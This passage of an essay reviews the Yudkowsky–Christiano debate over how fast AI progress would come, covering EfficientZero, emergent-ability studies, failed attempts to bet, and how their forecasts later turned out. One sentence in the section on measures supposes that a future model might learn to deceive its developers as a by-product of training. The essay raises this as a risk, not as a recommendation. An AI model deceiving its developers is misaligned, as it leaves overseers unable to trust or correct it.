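EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to predict how a game will go and then searches ahead through its predictions. MuZero learns from only a few numbers at each step, such as the reward it received. EfficientZero also compares its internal picture of the next screen with the picture it forms when the real screen arrives, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from. The alignment researcher Beth Barnes thought this improvement was obvious and was confused about why DeepMind hadn't made it, since people had been discussing the idea in about 2018.

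On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the EfficientZero result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". He considered this the part of AI research closest to general intelligence, and noted that DeepMind had put substantial effort into it. EfficientZero used 100,000 frames (his word for steps), he wrote, whereas MuZero had trained on 200 million. He cautioned that MuZero seemed to have scored higher and that he couldn't work out how many frames it would have needed just to match EfficientZero.

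Rohin Shah of DeepMind first read the EfficientZero paper's headline improvement as 1.7 and 1.8 times the previous best, then realised that it meant 2.7 and 2.8 times. He thought this was a bigger deal but still not crazy. Yudkowsky considered any ratio of scores meaningless. He wanted to know how much more play the older method would need to catch up, which is a sensible way to measure efficiency.

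Gwern guessed that MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero that learns repeatedly from stored games, would need about four times as much play as EfficientZero to reach the same performance. Ye and colleagues had compared EfficientZero with this version, which used 200 million frames, rather than with the original MuZero, which used 20 billion. Dividing 200 million by EfficientZero's 100,000 gives a factor of 2,000, but that ratio does not hold scores equal.

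Christiano suspected that the true figure was a little higher than four, but he was willing to work with four. He added that MuZero had never held the record on this test, which had belonged to SPR, a program from a small academic group. SPR made richer predictions than MuZero but lacked its search, so a large part of the new result came from combining the two methods. By his rough history, results on the test had improved fourfold in one year, twofold in the next, and now fourfold again. On this view, EfficientZero marked a good year in a field that had moved fast since it began. One commenter, who had written a paper on trends in this kind of efficiency, called the gain "a bit more than I would have expected this year" but not extremely off-trend.

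How surprised Christiano would be depended on how hard others had tried. If DeepMind had worked on the problem as much as the new team did and got nowhere, he would have given perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance to a big advance from a project of this size. If DeepMind had hardly tried, he would be much less surprised. He thought learning Atari in two hours had almost no economic relevance and that DeepMind might well not care about it. Ngo replied that DeepMind had put real work into Atari and regarded learning from little data as a step towards general intelligence. He asked whether its neglect of the problem, if it had neglected it, would count against the idea that people chasing AGI produce smooth progress. Christiano answered that most of the many questions one can ask about Atari are more interesting than this one. Shah said that DeepMind was large and varied enough that some of its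 researchers surely disagreed.

Yudkowsky then made what I take to be his best point in the exchange.

If EfficientZero could leap ahead because nobody had worked hard on its corner of the field for two years, the research that leads to AGI could leap ahead for the same reason. He asked whether Christiano's whole view depended on that research being in the mainstream, where many people work and much money is at stake. Christiano agreed that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He expected anything close to transformative AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021, and at least a thousand times more than this Atari test did. A big, valuable application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. For instance, he would be properly surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be crucial for making robots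 work.

Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had posted a graph of record results on AI tests as slight evidence for Christiano's view. He now argued that if surprising results in unprofitable fields don't count against gradualism, most of that graph shouldn't count in its favour. Christiano replied that most things people work on do improve gradually, and that even EfficientZero was quite gradual compared with the takeoff Yudkowsky described.

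One event could not have settled the dispute. A single jump is evidence for whoever thought jumps were more likely, but every field without one is weak evidence for the other side. Christiano argued that anyone who cites the surprises must also count all the times when researchers made only modest progress. Neither man produced such a count. Yudkowsky also hadn't given a probability, so there was no way to tell whether EfficientZero was strong evidence.

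### Finding a smooth measure afterwards

In all three cases, someone could find a measure on which progress looked regular, as Yudkowsky had said someone always could. His objection has some force, because a person who chooses the measure after seeing the result has a lot of freedom. Computer Go looked five or ten years ahead of schedule depending on the unit, and EfficientZero looked 2.8 or 4 times better depending on whether one compared scores or amounts of play.

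Christiano thought they could remove this freedom by choosing the measures in advance. If Yudkowsky believed that many plausible measures would jump, he should expect more jumps on any list drawn up today than a gradualist would. They could write the list, assign probabilities and wait for the results. The argument about the past thus led Christiano to offer to bet on anything Yudkowsky chose.

Shah proposed a rule for deciding which measures belong on the list. On his version of the gradualist view, a measure improves smoothly when many people are working hard to improve it and their effort is growing steadily. The rule covers perplexity, because developers train language models to reduce it. It supports few predictions about Go before DeepMind started working on it, or about learning Atari games in two hours.

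It also provides little evidence about abilities that nobody is deliberately training, which are the ones that worry people like Gwern. GPT-3 learned some arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. If a future model also learned to deceive its developers as a by-product, smooth improvement on its training measure would not be reassuring. Christiano would answer that companies will measure and pursue the valuable abilities long before takeoff, so few important ones will remain by-products. That is plausible for programming, which customers pay for, but less so for an ability that no customer wants.

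Christiano's position has a weakness too. Saying afterwards that not many people were working on a problem can excuse almost any jump. Christiano said that the amount of effort could be looked up, and that his surprise would change accordingly. But in the case of EfficientZero he was guessing at DeepMind's effort, and how much the result counted against him depended on that guess. To keep the excuse from covering almost any result, gradualists would have to say which fields are crowded before the results come in.

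### Later research on sudden abilities

Researchers have since tested much of what divided Gwern from Barnett and Christiano. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which models did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

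Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. It gets the whole answer right 3 percent of the time at 50 percent accuracy per digit, 17 percent at 70, 59 percent at 90, and 90 percent at 98. If researchers give credit only for complete answers, the ability seems to shoot up from almost nothing, but if they score each digit, they see steady improvement. This supports Christiano's remark about measurement artifacts. Still, the jump in usefulness is real, because a person who needs the sum done has no use for an answer with only three digits right. Scoring each digit mainly helps forecasters anticipate that jump.

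Other results support Gwern more. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. Models of different sizes with the same prediction error did about equally well on other tasks, so perplexity does carry information about abilities. On some tasks, though, performance stayed at chance until the error fell below a particular threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. This is close to what Gwern said about 0.80 and 0.90. Researchers find such thresholds by looking at models that have already crossed them.

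Some advance warning does seem possible. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict whether larger models could do it without that training. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power as the small ones, but the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was far larger.

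In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a measure much closer to what Yudkowsky had said he cared about. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa and colleagues, recorded how long skilled people took on a range of mostly software tasks, then found the length of task, measured by that time, that each AI could complete half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This trend in practical ability was smooth across the years in which GPT-3 had seemed to be a sudden advance. But the measure was devised after the fact, as Yudkowsky would have pointed out.

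In December 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released the month before, could handle tasks of nearly five hours, with a wide margin of error. Extending the trend of doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, gives a little under two and a half hours. The new model was therefore about one doubling, or seven months, ahead of the trend. This lead is smaller than the one Barnett had found for GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank but much the same in kind, since progress continued somewhat faster than expected. The trend did not predict which five-hour tasks the model would be able to do.

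## Christiano offers to bet on anything, and Yudkowsky's answer

The remark about people "caught flatfooted" came near the end of Yudkowsky's commentary on "Takeoff Speeds". When MIRI published the commentary online in November 2021, Christiano replied underneath, offering to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. He said he would start taking Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts proved roughly as good as his own on questions where they disagreed. At the time, he thought those views led to bad predictions about lots of everyday events.

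### Why there should be something to bet on

Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky might agree with him about everything until AGI, but he doubted it, mainly because of how Yudkowsky talked. He argued that Yudkowsky's claim that reality keeps surprising gradualists had to imply some difference in their predictions. If AGI was the only subject Yudkowsky could name where he expected to predict better, Christiano thought people should mostly ignore the bluster and Yudkowsky should probably stop it.

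Christiano replied similarly to Yudkowsky's claim that lines look straight only in hindsight. He thought they mostly looked straight beforehand too, and that this difference should also show up in forecasts.

Christiano also didn't trust his own judgment of which view the evidence favored. He constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky, such as a paper with a surprisingly large improvement or a lab failing to invest in bigger models. He saw more evidence on the other side, but he was judging both views himself, and he might be wrong about what Yudkowsky would have expected. Forecasts made in advance would correct for that.

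The argument from Yudkowsky's talk is strong but has a gap. Yudkowsky could say he meant people who had believed Hanson in 2008. When Christiano objected to the remark in a second thread, Yudkowsky put him in a "distinct and more clueful class" than those people. If only Hanson's followers were surprised, it doesn't follow that Yudkowsky and Christiano would forecast differently. But the original remark was about the sort of person taken in by Christiano's essay, so Christiano had good reason to think it included him.

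Christiano listed nine areas in which he expected to beat Yudkowsky. They included scores on AI benchmarks one, two and five years ahead, investment in AI, the value of AI companies, how far new papers would improve on the previous best result, and non-AI technology such as solar power. He also suggested ways to turn a general disagreement into a forecasting question, such as picking ten quantities and predicting how many would have a year with four times as much change as any year before it. He wanted both of them to publish their numbers and reasons, let informed readers point out facts they had missed, and then revise, so that the result would depend less on who happened to know a particular fact.

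### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied, without accepting or refusing, that he and Christiano had already spent a fair amount of time on Discord looking for things they would disagree about before the world started to end, and that the logs would appear later. He attributed their difficulty to overlapping near-term forecasts, since both of them extended existing trends, and to their interest in different subjects. For instance, he cared much less than Christiano about how much money people invested in Intel, so he had never really tried to develop expertise on it.

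He then suggested that Christiano didn't need an opponent. Christiano could make bold predictions about the next five years and build a reputation if they came true, as Amodei and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had done. It would be even better if Yudkowsky disagreed with some of them.

Yudkowsky had said much the same in September, when he and Christiano first debated live (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano offered a forecast about a chipmaker's share price, and Yudkowsky had no forecast of his own. He told Christiano that "there are bets you can win without my having to bet against you", because readers should be impressed by anyone who beats the market. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was welcome to make a counter-prediction, but that without one he couldn't later say that events had proved him right.

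In the November thread, Yudkowsky compared the situation to economics. He thought he knew more macroeconomics than a typical member of the effective altruism movement, to which many people in these debates belonged. He could therefore publish claims that seemed obvious to him but startling to them, and get credit years later even if nobody had disagreed. He admitted that he hadn't done this. He kept trying to write a book on the subject but had only isolated chapters and unfinished drafts. He was also trying to write his own account of the next five years, assuming the world would start to end in 2025, which his model didn't exclude. But he had been tired, and writing at length took stamina.

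The suggestion was partly reasonable, since a person can earn credit alone by beating a public forecast, such as a market price. But Christiano's complaint was about a comparison between two people, which requires forecasts from both.

### The search on Discord

Yudkowsky was right that they had tried. In their September debate, he and Christiano considered a bet on the earnings of AI coding assistants. Yudkowsky said he might bet on "literally anything else but that" against a definite forecast from Christiano. Christiano pointed out that this wouldn't work, because he would be no more surprised than Yudkowsky if the product failed to make money. They disagreed only about sudden large gains. Yudkowsky then worried that earnings were an unfair measure, since competition can keep a company's income far below the value of what it sells.

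Christiano's main lesson from that evening was that Yudkowsky didn't really expect large jumps in earnings, because regulation and general sluggishness would prevent them. That ruled out most of the easy questions, because money was Christiano's only general measure of whether a technology was a big deal.

A week later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky were comparing AI with older technologies. Christiano said he would be happy to learn that Yudkowsky simply expected AGI to be different from all those technologies, but he wished this would lead to "some before-end-of-days prediction" about the difference.

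Soon afterwards Cotra tried to arrange a bet herself. In the version she discussed with Christiano and Yudkowsky, they would take a set of performance tests and, for each, the existing trend between a model's size and its score. Yudkowsky would bet that within two or three years, models would score above the trend on more than an agreed number of the tests. Cotra thought they could get someone else to do the legwork if that was the problem.

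Yudkowsky agreed in broad principle to bet, but thought he could see how the attempt would fail. He imagined pointing out that AIs were taking less and less time to get from human level to far above it, and Christiano calling this a fine trend and betting that it would continue. Yudkowsky would object that the trend was part of his own view, and that a gradualist had to predict a constant time. Christiano would answer that he could follow trends like any other superforecaster, and they would fail to bet. Yudkowsky also believed that a trend was more likely to continue if a benchmark measured it, because people find ways to raise a score that others are watching. He expected people's own sense of a system's intelligence to be harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on.

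This is a problem with a single trend chosen during an argument, but less of one with Cotra's set of tests. She had named the trend in advance, so neither man could claim it for himself later. Yudkowsky also said that their disagreement would show up more clearly over a portfolio of benchmarks than on the next step of any one of them, which is a reason to bet on a set. He still worried that both would look up how often such trends had broken in the past and give the same answer. He may have been right, but they could have found out by each writing down a number.

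Yudkowsky was more interested in questions on which Christiano would bet against superforecasters. He said he would give Christiano credit for beating them, because it would show that Christiano's style of thought worked at all. Christiano didn't know whether superforecasters made public bets about AI. Shulman pointed out that they could bet on forecasts from a tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Christiano said he was still willing to bet if Yudkowsky's strategy was to look up what superforecasters said. But he thought it would probably be more useful to go back to the arguments, or to talk generally about what they expected in the next five years.

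Christiano added that he had offered to bet largely out of frustration with Yudkowsky's talk of surprise. If they agreed about everything observable and differed only in their predictions about AGI, he said, "that's fine and symmetrical". Yudkowsky answered that he had been trying to put his criticism more gently. When he tried to use Christiano's style of reasoning, it seemed to explain the past badly, and he couldn't see why it implied one thing and not another. Christiano thought that even this criticism should let Yudkowsky name some future case where the reasoning would go wrong.

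Yudkowsky then said that going straight to bets was too ambitious. He wanted to start from their different pictures of the final days and work backwards, asking whether each event would feel more like Christiano's world or his own. He named some events that would support Christiano's view, such as somebody spending trillions of dollars to train one model, and asked Christiano what events would make him start to worry that Yudkowsky was right.

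The search for a bet was most productive when Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on computing power, and that smaller jumps would surprise him as the field grew. Yudkowsky thought he would be extremely likely to win such a bet as stated. They then tried to work out how to judge it, using an imaginary DeepMind translation program as an example. They would have to decide which fields were crowded enough for a large gain to surprise Christiano. The cleanest evidence would be a new system that matched the old one's results with a tenth of the computing power, but Yudkowsky thought developers of expensive models were unlikely to publish such a comparison. DeepMind might also compare its program with a rival's from the year before.

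Yudkowsky ended up "increasingly optimistic" that the two of them had some notion of what would count against Christiano's view. Christiano said they should follow up and signed off. They had identified a kind of event that they expected to happen at different rates, but they hadn't settled the probabilities or the rules for judging it.

In the November thread, Christiano said he and Yudkowsky got stuck because Yudkowsky wasn't giving probability distributions, rather than because their distributions matched. The Discord talks mostly support this. Yudkowsky gave some percentages for whether an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, but elsewhere he usually predicted, without stating his own numbers, that they would agree with Christiano's.

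### Who should go first

Yudkowsky's suggestion that Christiano publish a five-year forecast became an argument about whose turn it was to make predictions. Christiano replied that most things aren't bold and predictable, that he and Yudkowsky had modest disagreements, and that he did not claim to know any deep secret about the world. He thought Yudkowsky read too many papers and press releases and wasn't familiar enough with what was happening on the ground.

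Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's complaint was that something Yudkowsky had said obliged him either to know already where they disagreed or to take it back. He said he didn't see how this followed. He still believed AlphaGo had surprised gradualists, judging by what they had said beforehand, but he didn't think he could work out from this what to bet on now.

Yudkowsky had a point, because it is possible to know that somebody is often wrong without knowing where they will be wrong next. But he could have bet on how many of a gradualist's forecasts would fail, without saying which, using either Cotra's set of tests or Christiano's ten quantities.

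Christiano answered that he had offered to bet on anything and had listed questions. He said that if Yudkowsky had issued him the same challenge, he would have picked a question and they would already have made some bets. He also said he thought Yudkowsky expected too many breaks in measurable trends, overestimated DeepMind's lead over the rest of the field, underestimated how much AI spending would keep growing, and generally expected AGI too soon.

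In the second thread, Yudkowsky said that Christiano had the narrower view of the future, since Christiano expected trends to stay on course while he himself thought they might stay on course or break. Someone who spreads probability over many outcomes can make few confident predictions, so Yudkowsky thought it natural for Christiano to go on the record, whether or not Christiano could find an exact disagreement between them.

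But a broad forecast can still be scored. Suppose Christiano gives an 80 percent chance that a product's revenue will grow by between 1.5 and 3 times next year, and Yudkowsky gives 40 percent. If growth falls in that range, the evidence favours Christiano by two to one. If it falls outside, the evidence favours Yudkowsky by 60 to 20, or three to one, even though he never had to say what would happen. Yudkowsky's appeal to breadth also fits awkwardly with his other answer, because if both men extend the same trend lines with the same confidence, his view isn't broader. To hold both positions, he would have to say that the extra breadth appears only over many trends or longer periods, as he had suggested on Discord.

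Christiano asked what he was supposed to do in Yudkowsky's game if one of them thought crazy things happened all the time and the other thought they happened rarely. His own predictions all felt boring to him. He gave several about how developers would train powerful AI and how large the models would become, but he didn't know what anyone could do with them without something to compare them with. They were bold compared with market forecasts or elite opinion, he said, "but so what?" He understood how to compare one forecaster with another, but mostly didn't know what it meant to evaluate one on an absolute scale.

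He saw an important asymmetry between them. He thought his beliefs about AGI also had consequences for near-term questions, and he expected to forecast those better because of them. If Yudkowsky's view of AGI had nothing to do with any near-term question on which they differed, then only Christiano's view could lose support before the end. There was a more ordinary asymmetry too. Christiano kept throwing out guesses, some of which would turn out wrong, while a person who says only that something wouldn't surprise him has no misses to show. He thought this was a lot of the reason why people mostly don't take part in such exercises. (He then admitted that he was being a bit unfair, since both of them had made an offhand guess about romantic chatbots and self-driving cars.)

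Christiano also had doubts about his demand, and said he didn't know whether making bets was a good use of time. He was inclined to do it because he thought Yudkowsky was taking part in good faith and would end up making different predictions, and because going over the arguments again was incredibly slow. But he thought it very plausible that they should just agree to disagree. In that case, he said, it had been "particularly bad" of him to claim the epistemic high ground, and he couldn't really defend it. He said he had found Yudkowsky's reading of his essay condescending and frustrating, and had wanted a nice way to show that Yudkowsky was more wrong than right.

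This was a generous concession, but it was mostly about his manner and the use of their time. It did not change his argument that talk of surprise should lead to forecasts.

Yudkowsky eventually took up one of Christiano's suggestions, about where AI profits would come from, and the two exchanged rough guesses about particular products. Yudkowsky described this as "just drawing images about the future", well short of a decent set of bets, but he thought it was a lot of progress over having no images.

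### How small disagreements add up

Christiano wanted a second person's numbers because a list of results can be misleading without them. He asked what he would learn if he made 20 forecasts of crazy events and two of the events happened. If he had given each a 5 percent chance, he would have expected one to happen, so he would seem to have done badly. But if Yudkowsky had given each a 20 percent chance, he would have expected four. The two events that happened would favour Yudkowsky by four to one each, or 16 to one together. The 18 that didn't happen would favour Christiano by about 1.19 to one each, or about 22 to one together. Overall, the results would slightly favour Christiano, by about 1.4 to one.

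At these same probabilities, Christiano's proposed batch of five would favor him by 2.4 to one if none of the events happened. Later in the thread, he gave an example of a bet with Yudkowsky on eight rarer events, at 4 percent and 12 percent. The table shows what each result would be worth if the questions are independent.

| Events that happen, out of eight | Chance if 4 percent is right | Chance if 12 percent is right | Evidence |
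|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 36% | 2.0 to one for Christiano |
| One | 24% | 39% | 1.6 to one for Yudkowsky |
| Two | 4% | 19% | 5.3 to one for Yudkowsky |
| Three or more | under 1% | 6% | At least 17 to one for Yudkowsky |

Christiano estimated in his head that the evidence would favor him by a factor of 2 if none of the events happened, and Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.5 if one did. A reader who started at 50 percent would move to 67 percent for Christiano in the first case and 62 percent for Yudkowsky in the second, which are modest shifts for eight questions. Even if Yudkowsky's 12 percent were exactly right, there would be a 36 percent chance that none of the events happened and the evidence favored Christiano.

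To reach odds of ten to one with such questions, at 4 and 12 percent, they would need nearly 60 on average if Christiano's numbers were right, and a little over 40 if Yudkowsky's were. At 5 and 20 percent, they would need about 25 and 17. Christiano's nine areas could have supplied 60 questions at about seven each, but many would not have been independent, because investment in AI, the value of AI companies and benchmark scores tend to rise together. If eight questions always had the same answer, a quiet few years would favour Christiano by only 1.09 to one, instead of two to one.

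Larger disagreements would provide evidence much faster. If one man gives an event a 75 percent chance and the other gives it 25, either outcome favours one of them by three to one, which is more than Christiano could gain from all eight of the smaller bets. But Yudkowsky expected it to be extremely difficult to find anything in the next five years that he would put at 75 percent and Christiano at 25. He said it wasn't easy even to find things he would put above 75 percent that weren't obvious to everyone. He wanted to get up to "a nice crawl first", and then perhaps to a small portfolio of crawls.

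## The forecasts that never became bets, and how they have turned out

Christiano and Yudkowsky made many forecasts while looking for a bet, and only a few were guesses about particular products. Others are scattered through the Discord logs, and Carl Shulman added several of his own. Most had no probability and many had no date, but after five years a fair number can be checked.

### Self-driving cars

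Christiano gave numbers most readily when someone asked about a particular year. In a discussion with Yudkowsky on 4 November 2021, he gave Tesla a one in three chance of having full self-driving by 2024. If Tesla failed, he gave a 10 percent chance that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, would be running in about half of the big US cities. At the end of 2024, Teslas still needed a driver's supervision, and Waymo was selling rides to the public in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Christiano had therefore assigned a probability of about 60 percent (two thirds times nine tenths) to what happened. That is a decent score, but it doesn't show who forecasts better, because Yudkowsky asked the questions without giving figures of his own.

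In 2022 Yudkowsky guessed, very tentatively, that AGI would kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. Read literally, this was already wrong, because Waymo had been selling rides in driverless cars around Phoenix since 2020. It provided about 15 million rides in 2025.

Yudkowsky presumably meant cars that can drive anywhere, which engineers call level 5 autonomy. A commenter tried to turn the guess into a bet on that basis. The commenter would win if the world lasted at least a month after the public could first get a car able to drive itself from an East Coast city to a West Coast one. Yudkowsky replied that by then the event Christiano confidently predicted, and on which he himself had no strong view, would already have happened, and that his model implied very little about how much time would remain after that. On the stricter reading his guess is unresolved, but he gave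 no probability, and "very tentatively" could mean 55 percent or a good deal less.

### Romantic chatbots

In the November 2021 comment thread, Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's "sheer impression" was that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before AI had "freedom-of-the-road". Christiano asked whether that meant something more ambitious than robot taxis and trucks, but never got a definition. Both forecasts could come true if robot taxis in a few dozen cities earned $10 billion, then the chatbots reached $1 billion, and only later could cars drive themselves anywhere.

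Neither market is close to its threshold. Appfigures, which tracks app stores, estimated in August 2025 that AI companion apps would earn about $120 million that year. At roughly $20 a ride, Waymo's 15 million rides come to about $300 million in revenue. Its rides had more than tripled in a year. If robot taxi revenue kept tripling each year, it would pass $10 billion in a little over three years, and Christiano would be right unless companion revenue nearly doubled every year until then.

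The chatbot figure is also hard to define, since it leaves out payments made outside the app stores and people who use a general chatbot for company. That second group may be large. A third of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries had used AI as a companion, according to a Gallup study covered by 404 Media (*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026). Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that 1.9 percent of messages to OpenAI's chatbot concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4 percent were games and role play. Counting the combined 2.3 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion as romance is far too generous, and it adds only $300 million. But the same method would give $1 billion once OpenAI's revenue passed about $43 billion, so who wins may eventually depend on the definition.

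### Machine translation

Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year in 2021 and that its value would grow closer to twofold than tenfold annually. He gave about a 60 percent chance to a more exact forecast, that most of the total growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, would come in years when the value grew less than threefold. For example, the forecast would just hold if the value doubled in each of three years and then grew sixfold in a fourth, because the three doublings together multiply the value by eight, more than the sixfold year does.

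Growing tenfold a year for five years would have turned $100 million into $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of the world economy, so the high end was never likely to last. Doubling every year would have produced $3.2 billion. The machine translation forecast is more exact and has a probability attached, but it can't be scored because nobody publishes reliable yearly figures for the technology's value, and Google gives much of it away.

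His forecasts for 2024 are easier to check. He expected written translation to be about as good as that of an above-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He expected spoken translation to work too, but to be slower and more expensive, and not to be included in ordinary video calls. These forecasts were all close. Google and Microsoft only began offering spoken translation in their video calls in 2025.

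Christiano's guesses about the translation business were less accurate. He guessed that Google would have a large lead, that translation would cost around one cent a word, and that total revenue would be in the tens of millions of dollars. At the 2024 WMT, the field's annual contest, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in nine of eleven language pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o could translate a word for about $0.00002, hundreds of times less than he guessed. Investors valued one translation company, DeepL, at $2 billion in May 2024, which would be unlikely if the whole industry's revenue were only tens of millions. Christiano had warned that these guesses would be easy to beat because he wasn't thinking hard about them.

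Yudkowsky said his model permitted large jumps in the use of translation. In a September 2021 conversation with Shulman, he named universal translators that finally work as a place to look for an upward break, but he put no more than 50 percent on things going so well. He thought GPT-3 already understood language well enough that good translation must be within reach, although people might go indefinitely without noticing.

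People noticed fairly soon that ChatGPT could translate. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025, less than three years after its launch, people were sending it about 800 million translation requests a week. That is a jump for one product, but it is less clear whether total use of machine translation jumped, since hundreds of millions of people already used Google Translate. The technology also arrived much as Christiano had described in his "boring" recipe, through one giant language model that handles translation along with many other tasks. Yudkowsky had said he would be much more impressed if translation helped people work across borders and raised world output, and there is little sign of that yet.

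### Spending and profits

The forecasts of continued growth in AI spending were right. Shulman predicted that the use of AI chips would "keep growing at enormous rates". Data-centre sales at Nvidia, the main supplier, more than doubled each year on average, from $10.6 billion in the year to January 2022 to about $190 billion in the year to January 2026. Yudkowsky had called this growth fairly plausible on his own view too, so it is little evidence for one view over the other. Shulman also expected buyers to get more value from the chips than they paid, which is still in dispute. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the Bank thinks share prices depend on AI delivering the profits that investors expect.

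Shulman expected spending on individual models to keep rising as well, though more slowly than when they cost under $1 million. Yudkowsky tried to work out what the gradualist view implied about this spending. GPT-3 had cost $12 million to train and was turning into products, so somebody ought to be willing to spend $120 million on GPT-4. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so Yudkowsky had made a good forecast by applying his opponents' method.

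Yudkowsky then estimated that the money would give GPT-4 40 times GPT-3's effective computing power, allowing for better algorithms. He lowered this to 30 after Shulman pointed to a slower measured rate of improvement. He said he wouldn't be terribly surprised if GPT-4 followed the trend on benchmarks and yet "somehow does not seem very much smarter" in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep tracking the benchmarks, and he was right. In OpenAI's own tests, people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of GPT-3.5, already a better chatbot than GPT-3, about 70 percent of the time. Shulman deserves only a little credit for this, since Yudkowsky had thought a gap between benchmarks and impressions more likely to appear at some point before GPT-6 than with GPT-4 specifically.

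Christiano's forecast about profits fared worse. He thought almost all AI profits would come from areas that had earned almost as much in recent years. Nvidia's profit rose from $4.4 billion to $29.8 billion in the year to January 2024, mostly because of AI chips. Nvidia's business was already established, but it had never earned nearly as much. OpenAI's revenue grew from about $28 million in 2022 to an annual rate of around $2 billion at the end of 2023. That growth doesn't fit the pattern he described, though it doesn't strictly count against his forecast because OpenAI was losing money.

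He had also said he would not be that surprised if people spent $1 billion a year on a technology and its profits jumped from nothing to $1 billion a year, but he would be really shocked if someone spent $1 billion and then made $100 billion a year. OpenAI, which lost about half a billion dollars in 2022, fits the first example. By Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion in combined annual revenue by July 2026, but only after spending tens of billions.

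### New techniques, and who finds them

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most directly about how much clever ideas would improve AI. The original paper on the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, reported matching earlier English–German translation results with about a hundredth of the computing power. The size of the gain surprised Christiano, and he counted it as evidence against his view. In a logged discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he predicted that such gains would shrink as fields grew. He expected the largest gains in translation to be under tenfold and falling, and those in tasks close to transformative AI to be under twofold. He told Yudkowsky not to "expect wins as big as transformers". Yudkowsky replied that he did expect more wins that big.

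In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 83 percent of the problems on a hard American mathematics exam for school students, against 13 percent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) that on some benchmarks such models were as big an improvement as the transformer.

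That favours Yudkowsky. Christiano has a partial defence, because his forecast was about teams that are small compared with everyone else working on a problem, and OpenAI was one of the largest. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model four months later, so the lead was brief. Neither man had given a probability, so nobody can say how much the event should count as evidence.

Shulman had said that a stronger sign of Yudkowsky's world would be huge kinks in the progress graphs for programming or Putnam problems (a very difficult university mathematics contest), caused by a local discovery much bigger than the transformer. The jump to o1 resembles such a kink, but the discovery behind it was not much bigger than the transformer, and part of the jump came from using far more computing power on each answer.

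The same models are evidence against Yudkowsky on a related question. Christiano thought GPT-3 seemed not to really understand what was going on, and expected this to disappear with bigger networks and perhaps a different training objective. Yudkowsky expected it to disappear only after a big architectural innovation. Judging by published designs, leading models are still transformers. Many now use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each word, but Yudkowsky had been inclined to call that a small change. o1 differed mainly in its training. Yudkowsky might say that this was the big insight he had in mind, and the two men never agreed on a list of what would count as architectural.

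Christiano also thought Yudkowsky overestimated DeepMind's lead. If Yudkowsky believed the lead was large, Christiano was right. OpenAI produced ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis in November 2026, placed only Anthropic's best model ahead of OpenAI's. But Yudkowsky had never said what share of future advances he expected from DeepMind, so he made no forecast on this point that could be proved wrong.

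### The Riemann hypothesis

The closest the September talks came to two numerical forecasts of the same event was on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Yudkowsky suggested it because he thought AI might solve it long before AI had much effect on the economy. If so, he could tell other people "SEE!" while there was still a year or two left.

On 22 September Christiano gave a one in three chance that an automated proof would come before world growth had held at 7 percent a year. Yudkowsky guessed 65 percent for a proof before the end of the world if the end was relatively far off, and 40 percent if it was only about five years away, since fewer people would have got round to the problem. The questions differ slightly, but Yudkowsky thought such growth would probably never come, so for him they were nearly the same.

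In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the hypothesis, while the world economy was growing at about 3 percent a year. This favours Yudkowsky by 1.2 to 1 on his lower figure and by about 2 to 1 on his higher one. The higher figure seems fairer, since a little over five years had passed without the end of the world, and it gives him roughly one bit of evidence.

Christiano had already said that he wouldn't make much of such a proof, writing on 24 September that it was "not that surprising". He thought growth of 7 percent would come fairly near the end, which left plenty of time for the proof to come first. He also wasn't sure where formal mathematics ranked among the useful things AI might do. Yudkowsky had his own doubt beforehand, that the problem might suit existing techniques that were still far from AGI.

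### Signs of Christiano's world

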